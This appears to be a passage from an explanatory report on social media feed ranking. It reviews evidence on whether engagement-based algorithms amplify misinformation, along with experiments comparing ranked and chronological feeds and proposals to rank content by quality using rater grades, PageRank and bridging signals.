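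Corsi (2023), in *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content*, tried to isolate the algorithm's effect by comparing tweets with similar engagement from accounts with similar followings. In 2.7 million tweets from January 2023, those linking to low-credibility sites got 19% more views than those linking to credible sites when the subject was COVID-19, and 96% more when it was climate change. The matching may have been too loose to rule out ordinary differences in popularity as the cause. Corsi sorted engagement and follower counts into only four bands each, and most of the difference came from tweets in the top band of both, which groups fairly popular tweets with hugely popular ones.

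The nearest thing to a recent update of the MAF comes from a European consortium led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback. It compares accounts that repeatedly post misinformation with credible accounts, by average interactions per post per 1,000 followers. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) gives these averages for October 2025, in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain:

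| Platform | Credible accounts | Low-credibility accounts | Other accounts | Low-credibility ÷ credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.7 | 8 | 3.0 | 11 |
| X | 1.26 | 11.9 | 18.1 | 9 |
| Facebook | 0.62 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 8 |
| Instagram | 4.3 | 13.3 | 16.8 | 3 |
| TikTok | 12.7 | 27 | 38.2 | 2 |
| LinkedIn | 1.6 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 1.4 |

The last column comes from dividing the averages. In its text, the consortium gives slightly higher ratios for X (10), Facebook (9) and Instagram (4), and reports that the LinkedIn difference is not statistically significant. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 1* (2025) gave earlier ratios, from spring 2025, of about 8 on YouTube, 7 on Facebook, 5 on Instagram and X, and 2 on TikTok. Low-credibility accounts have fewer followers, which can inflate engagement per follower, but their advantage remained when the researchers compared accounts of similar size.

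Science Feedback calls the ratio a "misinformation premium". On X, Instagram and TikTok, however, other accounts, many of which mainly share opinion, did better than the misinformers. This suggests that much of the "premium" on those platforms is a penalty for being a news outlet or a scientific institution. Mosleh and colleagues similarly found that the weak performance of well-known outlets such as *The New York Times* explained more of their result than any special success of bad sites. In Science Feedback's data for Facebook and YouTube, though, misinformers beat both of the other groups by a wide margin.

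TikTok had one of the highest MAFs in 2022 but one of the lowest premiums in 2025. The platform may have changed, but the difference between the two measures is at least as likely an explanation, since follower counts matter less where most views come from recommendations. TikTok also had the highest share of misinformation, 25%, in the consortium's sample of widely viewed posts on health, politics and similar subjects, compared with 15% on Facebook and 1% on LinkedIn. So a platform can show people a lot of misinformation while giving the accounts that post it only a modest advantage per follower.

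### What happens when the feed changes?

Researchers can test an algorithm more directly by comparing its feed with a chronological one. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 participants identical posts in different orders in a simulated Reddit feed. Posts lower down drew about 40% less engagement, but the order did not change how trustworthy people thought the posts were. A ranking system can therefore create some of the engagement that it later counts as evidence of interest.

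The largest such experiment on misinformation, a 2020 study of Facebook and Instagram, produced evidence against Allen's view. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that untrustworthy posts became more common when a chronological feed replaced the normal ranking. Users also saw more political content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook. Three months of the chronological feed had no significant effect on their polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

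Because the normal ranking included demotions, the result doesn't show what engagement predictions would do alone. Bagchi and colleagues later argued that temporary measures Facebook had introduced around the election may have produced the difference, in which case the algorithm was showing people less misinformation than usual during the experiment.

In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) ran 18 automated Twitter accounts in November 2022, during the same weeks as Allen's midterm figures. Twice a day, they recorded the first 50 tweets in each account's ranked and chronological feeds and checked them for 135 known election rumours. For accounts that mostly followed right-leaning users, at least one rumour appeared in 28% of sessions on the ranked feed, compared with 14% on the chronological feed. The difference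 was not significant for accounts with left-leaning or mixed networks.

Links to unreliable sites gave a more complicated answer, because the ranked feed showed far fewer links of any kind:

| Accounts followed | Unreliable links, % of all tweets (chronological → ranked) | Unreliable links, % of links (chronological → ranked) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly left-leaning | 0.7 → 0.1 | 3.8 → 9.0 |
| Mixed | 2.5 → 1.3 | 11.0 → 20.0 |
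| Mostly right-leaning | 5.8 → 0.7 | 31.5 → 29.3 |

Ranking reduced exposure to unreliable sites for all three groups, but for two of them it reduced links to reliable ones even more. The figure for the left-leaning group is based on only 14 unreliable links in the ranked feed. The automated accounts never liked or shared anything, so the algorithm had no personal history to learn from, and the results leave out the personalisation that worries Allen most.

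*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) studied 243 real users who spent one week on Twitter/X's ranked feed and another on its chronological feed. The ranked feed contained less news, but the news was of higher quality. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) found a similar effect on quality in a simulation. Switching from newest-first to a "Hot" ranking raised the average quality of what simulated users saw from 0.409 to 0.481 on a network like Facebook's, and from 0.423 to 0.482 on one like Twitter's. These results depend on assumptions about how people behave, so they show only that popularity ranking doesn't necessarily lower quality.

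Most of these studies compare rates, but a ranked feed also keeps people scrolling for longer, so it can lower the rate of harmful posts and still raise the total that people see. Duskin and colleagues describe a randomised experiment at Twitter in which ranking had this effect on abusive tweets. Looking at totals doesn't support Allen's case on Facebook in 2020, however. Without the normal ranking, the share of untrustworthy posts rose by 70% and time on the platform fell by 20%, so if people scrolled at the same speed, they still saw about 36% more untrustworthy posts (1.7 × 0.8 = 1.36).

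The evidence supports Allen more strongly on hostility than on misinformation. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the top ten tweets from the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The users answered questions about each tweet without being told which feed it came from. Ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall (by 0.06), but they liked the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18). This supports Allen's claim that engagement is a poor proxy for what people value, at least in politics. The study didn't measure whether any of the tweets were false.

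Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. Anger and hostility fell, but mainly because people saw fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same. A platform might do better, since the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had already selected half of them.

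*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large experiment, which assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations' posts appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, and political activists' posts 27% more often. Allen would recognise this pattern, in which users see less from sources with some claim to authority and more from those that provoke a reaction. But activists' posts are not necessarily false, and the researchers caution that the results may also depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

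Gauthier and colleagues also found that people who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations, while people who switched the other way didn't change. The ranked feed led its new users to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear after the algorithm was turned off. This helps explain why the 2020 study found no change in attitudes. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in other ways. But if this explanation is right, a chronological feed still reflects the algorithm's earlier influence, and experiments that switch ranking off will understate its effects.

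These experiments also don't test Allen's argument that ranking influences what producers post. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people gives the operators of a page in Macedonia no reason to post anything different, and the chronological feed used for comparison is full of posts by people who have spent years learning what the ranking rewards. To measure the effect on producers, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or community and wait for its creators to adapt.

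## What would ranking by quality look like, and would it work?

Allen models his alternative on Google Search, which, roughly, estimates each page's quality and its relevance to the query, and puts pages that do well on both at the top. In his 2024 article on Instagram's search, he describes how a social platform could do the same. Large platforms already use parts of the plan, and recent experiments with related changes found only small effects on usage. The hardest part is defining quality, which Allen makes sound easier than it is.

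### From a mission to a ranking

The plan starts with the good the platform wants to do. Google's stated mission is to make the world's information "universally accessible and useful", and Allen thinks the word "useful" lets Google decide which pages are good. He sees no comparable aim among Instagram's leaders, and calls Instagram's content philosophy "a bag of synonyms" for engaging.

The platform then publishes quality tiers based on its aim. Google has published its Search Quality Rater Guidelines, which tell paid raters how to grade search results, since 2015. Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley researcher, says in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that they run to about 200 pages. For Instagram, Allen would reserve the top tier for people who know and care about their subject and want to do their audience good. The bottom tier would hold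 accounts that care about neither their subject nor their audience and are exploiting that audience for quick money.

Raters grade a sample of posts for quality, and the platform trains models to predict grades for the rest, using the same technique it uses to predict likes. Predicted quality then replaces predicted engagement as the main part of the ranking score.

The last step is to balance quality against relevance, and Allen wants the balance to depend on the topic. Google's topic hierarchy places bulimia under eating disorders, which come under mental disorders, mental health and finally health. If Google runs out of good pages about bulimia, it can show good pages about eating disorders in general. For a hobby, staying on topic matters more. A simple version of such a rule would be

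score = w × quality + (1 − w) × relevance,

with a higher w for sensitive topics. Some invented values show the effect:

| Post | Quality | Relevance | Score for a health topic (w = 0.7) | Score for a hobby (w = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly on topic, middling quality | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Broader topic, high quality | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

A feed is harder to rank by quality than search results, because the user hasn't typed a query. The platform has to guess what is relevant from what the user has followed, watched and liked, so even a quality-based feed would probably need engagement data. Allen, for example, says he would use Instagram far more if it recognised that he loves mathematics and showed him creators who make good mathematical content. The platform could infer that interest from his past engagement, then use a quality score to choose the creators.

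### Who defines quality?

Allen says it is "pretty easy" to judge posts and accounts objectively against such tiers, and for some criteria he is right. The Integrity Institute checked the 20 most-viewed posts and links that Facebook listed in its periodic reports for 2021 and 2022. It asked whether the account was anonymous, the material was copied, a spammy network was behind it, or it had broken Facebook's rules. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 60% and 80% failed at least one test. Applying these tests doesn't require political judgment, and the copying test would have caught much of what the troll farms posted.

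But a rater can't see whether a creator cares about their audience, and an anonymous account may belong to a dissident or to someone in recovery. Allen asks readers whether they would rather see advice on bulimia from the Mayo Clinic or from a random account with no medical training. That choice is easy, but ranking two qualified doctors who disagree would be harder, and ranking political commentary harder still.

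Allen lets each company define quality and relies on publication of the definition to keep the company honest. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee interviewed alongside Stray, argues that ranking political and health posts by engagement is also a choice, so companies can't avoid deciding what to favour. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks engagement is neutral, but it doesn't show that the company should set the standard.

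One alternative is to ask users about individual posts. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used such surveys in some form. When Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time", views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. But surveys aren't neutral either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question it can use to justify a more controversial demotion.

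Users could also set the standard for their own feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to promote, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based one. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a system that builds a feed from goals the user writes in plain language. Both approaches allow for disagreement about what is good, but on most platforms at most a few percent of people use any ranking controls, so someone still has to choose the default for everyone else. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report on recommendation systems, suggests that small groups of users could deliberate at length about what the system should aim for, and that the platform could apply their conclusions to everyone.

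A platform can also judge a post's quality by who engages with it. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments that people with different politics engaged with tended to be of much higher quality than those popular with only one side. Ranking on this basis is called bridging, and it doesn't require the company to define a good political post.

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) propose a remedy that doesn't judge sources. Because X's score is a weighted sum, a post can rank highly on one-click reactions alone. Li and Gao would hold a post's score down unless the system also predicts enough replies and quotes, which take more thought. In their simulation, based on posts about the 2024 US election, this shifted exposure away from low-credibility sources without reducing engagement. Changing the weights instead had little effect or made matters worse. The weakness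 is that angry replies would count too, so users who knew the rule could write posts to provoke them, which is the behaviour Allen wants to stop rewarding.

### PageRank and how to cheat it

Allen's favourite quality signal is PageRank, which Google's founders published in 1998 and whose patent has expired. In its usual form, the score of account i is

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/L(j).

N is the number of accounts, the sum covers every account j that links to i, and L(j) is the number of accounts that j links to. The constant d is usually 0.85. Every account starts with a small equal share and passes on 85% of its score, divided equally among the accounts it links to. An account's score is also the share of time that someone would spend on it if they followed links at random and jumped to a random account 15% of the time.

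Suppose a network has only three accounts:

| Account | Links to | Receives links from | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Charity | Charity, diet page | 0.49 |
| Charity | Clinic | Clinic | 0.46 |
| Diet page | Clinic | Nobody | 0.05 |

The diet page gets only the starting share, 0.15/3 = 0.05, however many likes it has. The charity has just one incoming link, but it comes from the clinic, so the charity scores nearly as well as the clinic.

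In 2022, Allen tested PageRank on the data behind his Misinformation Amplification Factor. He scored social media accounts and websites together, then compared the accounts that fact-checkers had caught posting misinformation with the sources the fact-checkers had relied on for accurate information. Allen reports that sources of misinformation very rarely scored above 1.25, while accurate sources regularly scored above 1.5. One exception was the White House's Twitter account, which had a very high score but had posted a false claim.

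The test is easier than it looks because fact-checkers tend to turn to government agencies, universities and established news organisations, which many sites link to. PageRank can evidently distinguish such institutions from the typical spreader of a hoax. But the comparison did not include ordinary people who post accurate things, most of whom probably have low scores too.

Allen also cites a 2019 study in which the Stanford Internet Observatory searched Google for 13 topics related to conspiracy theories and found untrustworthy sources in the top ten results for only one. This is encouraging for quality ranking in general, but it is weaker evidence for PageRank itself, since Google combines PageRank with many other signals.

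Facebook had a score of this kind too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its ranking by 2019 included a PageRank-like measure for websites and "click gap", which took account of how much traffic a site got from elsewhere. The idea was therefore not new to the company when Allen proposed an authority score in his troll farm study that October. But a score for websites does little about a Facebook page that posts copied pictures and doesn't link to any site.

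People can fake links, as Google's founders expected. In the example above, suppose the diet page's owner creates seven fake accounts that link to the page, and has the page link to one of them instead of to the clinic. The diet page's score rises to 0.38, while the clinic and the charity fall to 0.10 each. A real clinic has links from many independent sites, so overtaking it would take far more work. A platform can deny the starting share to accounts it hasn't vetted, which leaves fake accounts with nothing to pass on. But then someone has to decide which accounts to vet, and the choice will favour those that are already well known.

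Allen's example of manipulation, from his conversation with Jackson, is the "miserable failure" campaign. Bloggers used those words as the text of links to George W. Bush's biography on the White House website, until it became Google's top result for the phrase. The White House site was already important, so the bloggers only had to make the biography seem relevant to the phrase. A ranking system therefore has to protect its measure of relevance as well as its measure of quality.

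People can also manipulate models that predict raters' grades. If they can reword a harmful post to get past a classifier, they can presumably write one that sounds expert. Allen's plan makes this harder by combining a post's content with its source's reputation, which takes longer to fake.

### The searches for "bulimia"

In January 2024, Instagram began blocking searches on eating disorders and self-harm, and gave "bulimic" as an example of a blocked term. Allen searched for "bulimia" and still got results. Three of the top 15 contained images that broke the National Eating Disorders Association's guidelines, for example by showing people while they were ill. Other posts promoted strange and very restrictive diets.

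Google's top results for the same word came from the Mayo Clinic, the National Eating Disorders Association, Britain's National Health Service, Johns Hopkins Medicine and the Cleveland Clinic. Allen then used Google to search only Instagram, and again found mostly medical organisations, including the Child Mind Institute and an eating disorders centre at the University of California, San Diego. This second search shows that Instagram had good posts on the subject and that an outside company could find them with its own ranking.

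Allen also calculated PageRank for 20 million Instagram accounts using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. He scored each account by percentile, so a score of 90 means a higher PageRank than 90% of the accounts in the data. Accounts that didn't appear in the data scored 0. Most of the accounts that Google found on Instagram had fairly good scores, and some were among the highest on the platform. Almost none of the accounts in Instagram's own results had any PageRank, and the three that posted the inappropriate images had none.

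This is a small test. Allen counts 3 problematic posts among 15 results for "bulimia" and concludes with 95% confidence that more than 5% of the results are problematic. The arithmetic is right if the 15 posts are a random sample of the results, but they were the ones Instagram ranked highest. Even if they were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 48% (the two-sided 95% interval). The test also covers only one medical query, which is close to the best case for ranking by authority because there are recognised experts and most people would want to hear from them.

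The results also illustrate the danger of favouring institutions. If about 14 of the 15 accounts had no PageRank, a rule excluding such accounts would have removed the three whose images Allen objected to and roughly 11 others. Some of those others may have been people describing their recovery, which is a reason to search Instagram rather than a hospital's website. Allen replies that the one authoritative account in Instagram's results belonged to an influencer, so PageRank wouldn't eliminate independent creators. He would also rank a creator with medical training above one without. But a score of 0 often means only that few websites have linked to someone, as is likely for most newcomers and many people who write in less widely used languages. PageRank is safer as one input to a quality score than as a condition for appearing at all.

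When Allen checked other platforms, X and Tumblr returned posts that advocated bulimia, and TikTok blocked the search. YouTube returned mostly results from medical organisations and major news outlets, although it relies heavily on engagement elsewhere. It also uses predictions of whether a video is authoritative, so a platform may be able to fix its most sensitive searches without rebuilding its whole ranking.

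Allen also describes failures at Google. Its image search for "bulimia" returned inappropriate pictures, many of them from reputable sites, and a search for "thinspo", a term for images that promote extreme thinness, put a Tumblr page third. Tumblr is an important site with many links, but the site's reputation is no guide to what a particular user has posted there.

### Building integrity in from the start

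A better score won't last if the company still judges its engineers by engagement. In its 2021 slides on ranking, the Integrity Institute therefore recommends company-wide targets and launch metrics for quality that are independent of engagement, platform growth and user surveys about content. Companies could keep their other metrics, but they would also have to evaluate every ranking change on these quality metrics. For Instagram, Allen suggests measuring whether its search results are as safe as Google's for the same query.

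The exclusion of surveys is surprising because Cunningham and colleagues, including Allen, later named surveys about individual posts as one of the two most promising tools. The two positions are compatible if a platform uses surveys to rank posts and a different measure to check the result. Ranking posts with a model trained on survey answers should improve survey answers, so better answers are weak evidence that the feed has become less harmful.

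The Institute also wants platforms to examine every new feature for possible abuse while designing it. It singles out reshare buttons, which abusers often use. It recommends limiting functions that are easy to misuse, for example by capping how many people a new account can reach or how often someone can post the same thing in different places. These limits would have hindered the operators in Kosovo and Macedonia without anyone judging the quality of their posts. They would also inconvenience a charity that announces an event in 30 local groups.

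Finally, the Institute asks platforms to disclose their goals for ranking, the most important inputs, the models that raise a post's score and the way the scores are combined. X has disclosed some of this. It published much of its recommendation code in 2023 and released a new version in January 2026. In August 2026 it published new weights, which cut the value of a predicted reply from 13.5 to 5, as Li and Gao note. Disclosure let Li and Gao rebuild the 2023 system and test changes to it, but X didn't have to adopt any of those changes.

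The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, whose working group included Allen, turns several of these ideas into policy recommendations. It says platforms must publish the weights in their ranking and the metrics they use to evaluate the teams that build it. Platforms would also have to offer at least one feed designed for users' long-term benefit and make such a feed the default for minors. They would have to continuously run experiments that withhold changes from some users for a year or more, publish the results, and let independent auditors check them.

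The report defines long-term value by users' "deliberate, forward-looking preferences and aspirations". Allen's standard is slightly different. He writes that people in eating disorder communities can be deeply invested in them. Some would presumably say, after careful thought, that they want more of the same posts, but Allen would still want Instagram to show them something else.

### Would people use the platform less?

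The quality measures that Facebook and YouTube have tested reduced usage at first and increased it later. Iyer told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse figures now for a benefit that takes two years to appear. Most platforms don't run experiments that could detect that benefit. *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute follow-up based partly on conversations with product managers, reports that few platforms keep a comparison group for longer than a business quarter. It also reports that companies often tie employees' performance targets to engagement.

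Meta has since reported a case where the benefit came sooner. It asked Facebook users how well short videos matched their interests, trained a model to predict the answers and added the predictions to its ranking. In a test on more than 10 million users, total engagement rose by 5.2%, retention improved and violations of Facebook's rules fell by 0.34%, according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). The retention result is useful because, in 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that such surveys help retention.

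But a video can match someone's interests without being high quality in Allen's sense. A person absorbed in extreme dieting might truthfully say that a harmful video matches their interests very well. The drop in violations was also tiny. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta researchers, proposes asking users whether they intend to come back for similar content. That question is even closer to what the company wants, but it is no better at measuring quality as Allen means it.

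Two studies of news come closer to his proposal. *Personalization, Engagement, and Content Quality on Social Media* (Moehring, 2024) evaluated an algorithm for Reddit that promotes credible publishers. The algorithm substantially increased those publishers' share of engagement and slightly reduced total engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The researchers assigned 9,386 users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative added posts from 95 credible news organisations on topics that interested the user. The others promoted posts that might bridge political divides.

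Across all five alternatives, daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X. Hostility between political camps fell by 0.03 standard deviations. The feed with added news reduced it most, by 0.044, but the study was too small to show that this feed was better than the others. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that people's knowledge of the news didn't improve overall and that they rated their experience slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The organisers suggest that reading more about the other side may be "kind of a downer".

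An experiment on Bluesky had a better result. Researchers assigned 2,000 users to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or one that favoured constructive discussion and demoted toxic posts and extremely prolific accounts. The third feed showed less toxic content than the engagement-based one, and after the 2024 election its users enjoyed Bluesky more, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). The experiment lasted only eight weeks, and Bluesky's users lean left.

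People may not click on better sources even when they want to see them. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. A platform that ranks by quality would therefore have to keep doing so even when its engagement data seemed to show that users don't prefer better sources.

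Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform itself adopts such a ranking, partly because their extension couldn't change feeds on phones and partly because creators would start making the kind of content the new ranking promotes. Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommendation system that would let Bluesky users choose feeds ranked this way.
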